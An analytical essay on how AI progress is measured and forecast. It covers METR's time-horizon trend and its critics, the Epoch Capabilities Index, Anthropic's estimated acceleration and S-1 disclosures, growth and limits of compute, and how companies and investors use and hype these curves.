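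Ge and colleagues' fit looked impressive partly because they minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of minutes. Scoring in minutes makes the result depend almost entirely on the latest models, which have the longest horizons. If a curve is 10% off for a model with a 160-minute horizon, the error is 16 minutes, or 256 when squared. If it is ten times too high for a model with a one-minute horizon, the error is nine minutes, or only 81 when squared. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold error would count far more than the 10% one. A curve can therefore score best in minutes while missing most of the early record by a wide margin. Ge and colleagues admit that the comparison with METR's exponential isn't fair, because the methods differ and their own models have more parameters.

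New data soon contradicted the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling could not be much above twice that, or 4.6 hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026. Even the bottom of that model's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

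The two-factor model held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. By then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models, so a plateau that summer might have been hard to see. Results on the longer tasks in the November update show no sign of a plateau. This is evidence against the date Ge and colleagues gave for the slowdown, but not against their broader claim that growth depends on new breakthroughs.

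Growth could also be faster than exponential. An AI that could do anything a person can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Kwa thinks this is a good argument that growth in horizons will eventually speed up, but he warns that there is very little data on how much. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the number that controls this speedup can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

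### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the formula's straight line with a curve that could rise at different rates for different lengths. The assumption held fairly well for most lengths, but the curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one.

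An AI that can handle three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to handle 30-minute tasks, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Both steps are tenfold and look equally tall on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all 12 of their measures, though most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mainly models from the period of GPT-4. The two versions gave nearly the same answers for the most capable AIs.

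This affects how to interpret the results from 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed the flat stretch and a modest gain in ability could produce a large jump in measured task length. It can't explain the later growth, because the best models of early 2025 were already at about 50 minutes and the line has kept climbing steeply through a range where difficulty does rise with length.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability at its tasks and labelling it in minutes. If so, the trend line is more trustworthy than the minute values attached to it. They also note that METR's method doesn't build in the exponential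 trend, because it doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons.

### An index without a unit

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, so its trend is worth comparing with that of the broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both use item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

The technique can compare models that took different sets of tests, provided that some of those sets overlap. Suppose an older model scores 30% on a medium test, and a newer one scores 70% on that test and 20% on a hard test that the older model never took. The scores on the medium test show the gap in ability between the models, and the newer model's two scores show the gap in difficulty between the tests. If both tests separate strong and weak models equally well, the older model would score about 4% on the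 hard one. Repeating this over many models and benchmarks puts them all on a common scale, including old models that would score zero on today's tests and new ones that would score 100% on tests from 2020.

The drawback is that a point of ECI doesn't correspond to anything outside the index, whereas METR can express ability as minutes of human work. If the ECI rises by the same number of points every year, nobody can tell from the index alone whether ability is growing linearly or exponentially. But a change in the yearly gain is still informative.

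Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures, including the ECI, and found a clear one in several of them around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and said it would like more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. The ECI and METR's chart agree, which is reassuring, but both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Both lines would steepen if developers simply got better at training models for such tasks.

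### How METR estimated Anthropic's pace

The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before comes from an index of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

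METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, known as AECI, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. How firm that number is depends on which uncertainty one counts:

| Source of the figure | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
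| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval excludes no change, but the range across other methods nearly includes it, so the choice of method matters as much as the noise in the data. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

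METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is an informal judgment that neither figure would surprise its staff, though Mowshowitz presents it as a confidence interval. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, in line with the figure AI Futures adopted. But METR called the 80% substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

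News coverage omitted some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary with the claim that Anthropic is developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI does best, and its baseline is an average over 19 months. A doubled pace on the index means that the models gained as many points in the last year as they would have gained in two years at the old rate, not that they are twice as good.

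If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, doubling its pace would halve the time task length takes to double. The baseline period already had the faster trend, so the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8, and task length would grow about a hundredfold a year. METR's public chart shows nothing close to that so far, but it averages over all the leading developers since 2024, so a recent change at one company would barely affect it.

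Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. It had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it was removing information that could speed up its competitors. In return, METR was allowed to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

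The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Twice the task length, not twice the ability

A doubled time horizon is different from a doubled capability, though many people equate the two. The table uses METR's formula to show how different they are. It doubles the horizon of the invented AI from the start of this section, from 128 minutes to 256, by raising *a* from 4.2 to 4.8.

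| Time a person needs | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 78% |
| 128 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 24% | 37% |
| 40 hours | 7% | 13% |

The success rate rises by no more than 15 percentage points at any task length. An employer who uses the AI mainly for 16-minute jobs would see its failure rate fall from 14% to 8%, which is useful but doesn't make the AI twice as good a worker.

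A simple model of long tasks shows how steady improvement can produce exponential growth in their length. Suppose a task consists of many steps, one mistake ruins it, and the AI gets each step right 99% of the time. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. At 99.5% accuracy that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.75% to 277. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length, even though accuracy barely moves. Ge and colleagues cite work by Akshit Sinha and others that makes this argument in more detail. The model is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, but it shows that the same progress can look tiny when plotted as accuracy and very large when plotted as task length. Which measure matters depends on whether one cares about single steps or finished projects.

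Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, either. In the note for METR, Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. And if an AI needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each will take a person longer to fix. To use horizons to estimate how much AI speeds up research, one would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and redoing the work.

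Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR's older tasks are all self-contained, while people who work on something for months usually do it with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone who reports to a manager every week, or that it could work alone for three years. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

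### Scores that stop at 100%

The opposite mistake is to look for exponential growth in ordinary test scores, which can't go above 100%. Consider a benchmark on which a model's odds of a correct answer double every six months, starting from a score of 2%. This is about as steady as progress can be. The scores at first seem to double as well, so someone who fits an exponential to the first few will soon predict the impossible:

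| Months | Actual score | Score if it kept doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 8% | 8% |
| 18 | 14% | 16% |
| 24 | 25% | 32% |
| 30 | 40% | 64% |
| 36 | 57% | 128% |

The scores trace an S-curve even though the underlying progress never changes pace. The same test can therefore make AI seem to be taking off when scores are low and stalling when they are high. METR created its measure partly for this reason. Ge and colleagues explain that METR wanted a quantity with no upper limit because bounded scores can't show whether growth is exponential.

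Scores near 100% need particularly careful interpretation. The best FrontierMath result rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. The score a little more than doubled, but the share of problems that AI failed to solve fell tenfold, from 60% to 6%, and the odds of success rose about 24-fold. However fast AI improves, the score can rise by at most six more percentage points, and by less if some of the remaining problems contain errors.

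## Growth in computing power and what it buys

Computing power can be measured by counting calculations, but capability has no natural unit. Charts of compute are therefore more reliable than charts of capability, though people often treat the two as the same thing. One figure in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has the caption "The exponential growth of AI model capabilities", yet it includes doubling times for research and investment alongside those for technical performance. Investment is an input to AI and performance is an output, so fast growth in one doesn't establish fast growth in the other.

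### Four quantities behind one word

"Compute" can mean several things. The size of the largest training run is the number of calculations a developer used to train a single model. Chip sales measure the computing power that buyers add each quarter, and installed capacity is the total of those sales so far. Agent capacity is how much agent work the installed chips could do at once. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from November, with estimates from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

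| Quantity | Latest growth estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold a year since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 9 months |
| Total installed capacity | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | 8.7 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | 5.5 months |

Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies a quantity by 125 and 2.5-fold annual growth by about 16, so it matters a great deal which rate a chart shows.

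The computation used to train models has grown the most steeply of these measures. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate so far is about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But about half of all notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, which people most want to know about.

Growth in chip sales has already slowed. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power sold per quarter was growing about sixfold a year, doubling in under five months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

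Installed capacity follows sales with a lag. After a surge in sales, the total keeps growing quickly for a while because new sales are still large compared with everything sold before. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its latest figure, 2.6-fold, is close to the growth rate of sales, as expected. By the end of 2025 the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because chips take months to install.

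Agent capacity grew faster than raw compute largely because newer chips have faster memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of an open model with a trillion weights running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. In theory, reading the weights for a 1,000-token answer takes almost 0.9 seconds, while the calculations for one user take less than a thousandth of a second.

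Operators share that reading across hundreds of users at once. This works less well for agents, because their long records of files and earlier steps also take up memory. By the same estimate, the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for the longest agent-style ones. A count of operations per second does not capture this difference, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The 4.6-fold figure is still an estimate of what the chips could do and does not measure how many agents are at work. Epoch AI also expects that pace to slow.

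### The early scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' errors in predicting text shrank in a regular way as compute grew. The relationship was a power law:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times the compute cuts error by about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰), which would take almost nine years if compute grew fivefold a year and about 15 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Training smaller models on more text gave better results for the same compute, but the returns to additional compute still diminished.

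These laws describe errors in predicting text, which are a poor guide to what a model can do. In the simple model described earlier, an AI's task length doubles whenever its error rate per step halves. If that error rate fell only as fast as the power law predicts, task length would double about every nine years, but METR's doubling time is a few months. Either small gains in prediction bring much larger gains in some skills, or something other than bigger training runs has driven much of the progress, and probably both are true.

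### Trial and error, and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and have let models reason at length before answering. Both changes made a model's ability depend less on the size of its training run.

*METR time horizons* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues which found that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete had both grown three- to fourfold a year. Task length then sped up to about tenfold a year without a matching jump in compute. After two years at the faster pace, task length is about ten times what the old trend would have produced, or roughly two extra years of ordinary progress. Developers made that gain with little compute beyond the usual growth, but they may not be able to repeat it once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute.

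A training run uses compute once, whereas longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer. A model that reasons for ten times as many tokens needs at least ten times the compute per answer. In practice, the capabilities of the best models therefore depend partly on installed computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A chart of the largest training runs leaves out most of this compute.

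### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a better method needs a third of the compute, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in "effective compute". *METR time horizons* puts that growth at about tenfold a year. Physical compute grows three- to fourfold a year, which implies that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold.

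This estimate is much less certain than a count of chips. Researchers infer it from how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same test score, so flaws in the tests also affect the estimate. Falling prices are consistent with it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history, but cheaper chips also contribute to the drop.

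### Why the spending has to multiply

Computing power can keep growing at its current rate only with ever-larger increases in spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together, these would increase the computing power sold about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales. If spending stayed level, the computing power sold would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. The largest training runs depend even more on rising spending, since their cost grows 3.5-fold a year.

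The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has increased its output, by renting a growing share of that output. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute then running. Epoch AI calculated in May that if they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. If the total instead grew 2.6-fold a year, the more recent figure, they would need every AI chip in the world by late 2029.

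After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to raise spending about 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching 1% of world output. Three years of 2.7-fold growth would take it to almost a fifth, which is not believable unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

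### Power, chips and finance

Epoch AI's publications differ on how long the growth can last. The November dashboard says current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". The May essay predicts a change within a few years and calls the scaling of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The essay is more convincing about the leading developers, because it explains where their extra chips have come from and why that source runs out.

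Finance may be the first limit on growth in computing power. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow to spend more, but the pace of growth then depends on lenders as well as customers.

Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it rests on partial data, such as the tokens Google processes. But rental prices for chips had risen about 30% by May, as would be expected in a shortage.

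Electricity supply limits how quickly companies can open new sites. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's electricity use, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and the largest planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. At that rate, the doubling time would slow to about 11 months, although a company could still announce a bigger site or link several together.

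Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. On the current trend, training runs for leading models would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else made up the difference, annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

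None of these limits would stop progress. Developers would keep using their existing chips, replace them over time with better ones, and go on improving their methods. A slowdown would show up as a longer doubling time, which is hard to see on a linear chart.

### Could AI research make up for missing chips?

People who expect fast progress reply that AI could do more of the research and find better methods, so that developers need less additional compute. The shift to reinforcement learning shows that a new method can speed up progress without a jump in compute. How much faster methods would have to improve depends on how far compute growth falls. Suppose a developer's compute now grows fourfold a year and its methods improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold:

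| Growth in compute | Improvement in methods needed for 12-fold growth | Speed of that improvement compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.0 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.8-fold a year | 1.4 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 8-fold a year | 1.9 |

The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If AI sped up improvements in methods by that much everywhere, it could more than offset a fall to 2.5-fold growth in computing power, but not a fall to the 1.5-fold growth that better chips alone would provide.

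Its weak point, which Davidson raised, is that the research itself needs compute for experiments. Developers might get around this by running smaller experiments or making better choices about what to test, but AI models have so far done worst at choosing what to test.

### From chips to useful work

Compute data are good evidence of physical growth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates its totals from company revenues, chip prices and media reports, and most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With a nine-month doubling time, an error of that size shifts the curve by about five months. The totals assume each chip runs at its rated peak speed, which chips rarely reach in real work. If that shortfall stays about the same from year to year, it hardly affects the growth rate.

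Capability scores are poor evidence of usefulness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the organization tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index.

It is even harder to judge danger from a chip count, because the same chips serve very different purposes. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses posts for Instagram. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at once, or use all the chips to rank videos. An inspector who knew only the number of chips could not tell which the company was doing, or whether a model trained on them would follow its instructions.

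## How companies and investors use the curve

Investors must fund each increase in computing power, usually before any revenue arrives. AI companies tell them that more spending will buy more capability, and that customers will pay for the result. Past results support the claim about capability much better than the claim about customers.

### One scaling law, two shapes

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case briefly in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. He first says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In symbols, I = k · log₁₀(R), so every tenfold increase in resources R adds the same amount k. Intelligence therefore rises in a straight line when spending grows exponentially. On its own this is a poor pitch, since each step costs ten times as much as the last but adds the same amount of intelligence.

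Altman responds to this by claiming that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and concludes that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". If each step costs ten times as much as the last, it also has to be worth about ten times as much, and super-exponential growth in value would eventually exceed that rate. Altman supports his claim about intelligence with scaling laws and his claim about prices with a worked example, but he gives no figures for value, on which the return depends.

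He claims that a given level of AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, whereas Moore's law, in his version, doubled performance every 18 months. This helps customers, but a company that sold the same model for a tenth of the price would have to sell ten times as much to maintain its revenue.

Altman describes the scaling laws as logarithmic, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes them as exponential. He writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Both descriptions can fit the same progress, which can look like a straight line on an index such as the ECI and like an exponential when measured in task length. An investor who hears "exponential" should ask which quantity is growing exponentially and whether anyone pays for it.

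In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman announced that "the takeoff has started". Later in the essay he says progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. That fairly describes an exponential, but an exponential has no moment of take-off, so the description undercuts his opening. By July 2026 he was saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) rejects that claim.

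Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". They may well be, but a pitch can be accurate. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that autumn's mathematical proofs confirmed his prediction.

### Bars, bugs and METR's score

More people see product launch charts than read such essays. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a bar chart of scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, labelled 52.8%, was taller than the bar for the older model o3, labelled 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as GPT-4o's, labelled 30.8%, when it should have been more than twice as tall. Altman called the chart a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected it. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored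 74.9%, which was 5.8 percentage points higher than o3.

Viewers could catch that mistake by reading the labels, but it is harder to notice when a correct number is missing a condition. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the full successes relied on the same two bugs, which had already been fixed, and the test setup left out some of the browser's defences. Without those two bugs, the model fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. Anthropic published both figures, but the 72% figure is more attention-grabbing.

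METR's chart is more useful to an AI company than the company's own charts because an outside organization produces it. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reports in the April 2026 article reprinted by The Star that OpenAI and Anthropic "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. Roose says it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

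His article is good evidence that investors pay attention to the chart, but weaker evidence that it affects their investments, since he names none that depended on it. METR gets free computing credits from the big AI companies but no money, and relies mainly on philanthropy. Its researchers were more restrained than many people who cite them. When Roose asked for the probability that an intelligence explosion would start in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%.

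The competition could eventually make the measure unreliable, because a company that can use a high score to raise money has a reason to train its models on the kinds of tasks METR uses.

### What Anthropic told the stock market

A company has to be more careful in a securities filing than in an essay. American law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if they include suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a better guide than a podcast to the claims the company will defend in court.

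Anthropic's S-1 filing makes the curve part of its business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets that plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. The company meets it when AI progress doubles in pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the filing's account changed over two weeks:

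| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last version says Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen current models do. It also drops a sentence saying the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

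Counting expectations makes sense because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is months old, and a safety rule based only on scores will come too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but could not share them.

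Zinner found no separate notice of the announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is some evidence against reading it as a boast, even though it came eight days before Anthropic priced its shares. Anthropic had also played down its acceleration that summer. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The public wording was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

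### A $1.5 trillion listing in a falling market

Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). That valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. In a video for investors, Amodei said AI could create "an age of miracles" if the company got things right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy the price was "too rich", given how little anyone knows about the size of the market or how well Anthropic can fend off competitors.

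At this price, investors are counting on a great deal of growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so investors paid about 22 times annual revenue. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, which would take all of its revenue for about 13 years at the third-quarter rate. If revenue were $68 billion in the first year and doubled every year after that, total revenue would pass the committed amount in the fourth year.

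Other companies are raising money on a similar scale. In June, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

AI shares still fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, and the Nasdaq Composite ended about 12% below its October record. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the fall to midterm voters' support for limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites worries about financing and the return on AI spending. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4%, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite was still about an eighth below its record.

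These falls are poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. On 5 November, the day of the worst losses, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Nvidia lost 7.8% on 4 December amid reports that its quarterly accounts would be late. The company then disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). These accounting problems are serious for shareholders but have no bearing on what AI can do.

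The falls are better evidence of whether capability turns into profit. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. The model was one of the highest-scoring in the world but had failed to lift sales. Anthropic's shares, meanwhile, rose more than 4% to a record on 4 December. Investors were not abandoning AI altogether, and some were betting on a different company.

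Share prices can still affect the curve later, because growth in compute depends on growth in spending. Reuters reports that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, hit a record on 5 November. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to be added in the United States in 2028.

In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. People who cite the crash to dismiss this autumn's losses should also be wary of treating the earlier gains as proof that the curve was real.

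### When a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have studied how forecasts like these affect the technologies they describe. Harro van Lente described the basic process in the 1990s. Someone promises that a technology will reach a certain point, and the promise attracts money and staff. Other people then make plans that depend on it, so the promise becomes a requirement. The work done to meet that requirement may make the promise come true. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, surveys the field.

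Moore's law held partly because the chip industry planned around it. Gordon Moore extrapolated his 1965 forecast from a few years of data. By the 1990s the industry was publishing joint roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would need and by when, and thousands of engineers were working to a schedule that assumed the doublings would continue. Equipment makers developed machines for the next generation because they expected chip makers to want them, and chip makers committed to it because they expected their rivals to have it. Any company that doubted the trend risked falling behind.

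But expectation could not keep progress from slowing as transistors approached the size of a few dozen atoms and factories became more expensive, and the industry published its last joint roadmap of that kind in 2016.

Anthropic's compute commitments follow the same pattern. Its growth forecast helped it raise money and sign contracts that now oblige it to grow. A forecast can increase inputs more easily than results, because a company can order more chips but can't be sure they will lead to a discovery. If the trend on the chart continues, that may be partly because investors believed in it, and it could break before AI reaches any technical limit if they lose confidence.

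*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the biggest AI promises are too vague for anyone to notice if they fail. Unlike ordinary hype, which is short-lived and often ends in disappointment, "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some distant, undefined time. This makes it nearly impossible to check now and lets it keep attracting money. Vagueness also helps because a general-purpose technology can be given a new purpose after a failure, whereas a drug such as insulin either works or doesn't. Deep hype suits venture capital, which funds companies long before they make a profit.

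The promises of Altman and Amodei fit this description to varying degrees:

| Promise | Deadline | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that find novel insights (Altman) | Likely 2026 | Yes, and AI has since proved major theorems |
| Robots that do tasks in the real world (Altman) | Possibly 2027 | Partly, since he doesn't name the tasks |
| "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei) | Likely after a year or two more of scaling | Partly, since there is no agreed test |
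| Everyone can draw on as much intellect as all of humanity had in 2025 (Altman) | 2035 | No, since the quantity has no unit |
| "An age of miracles" (Amodei) | None | No |

The term "deep hype" fits the last two rows well but the first poorly. The paper is theoretical, based on statements by AI leaders, and doesn't test whether vaguer promises raise more money. Its claim that artificial general intelligence isn't technically feasible has also become harder to defend. The near and distant promises probably support each other, since an investor who sees the 2026 forecast come true has some reason to take the 2035 forecast more seriously, even though no one could say what would count as meeting it.

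### Are the warnings advertising?

The charge that warnings of doom are marketing has some support. *Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) argues that talk of AI's dangers, and even calls to regulate it, can bring the industry more attention and investment. Warnings do get attention. When Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks in January 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. A warning also implies that the product is powerful. But Sramek and Yatani don't measure any effect on investment, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, too short a time to show whether its warnings move the price.

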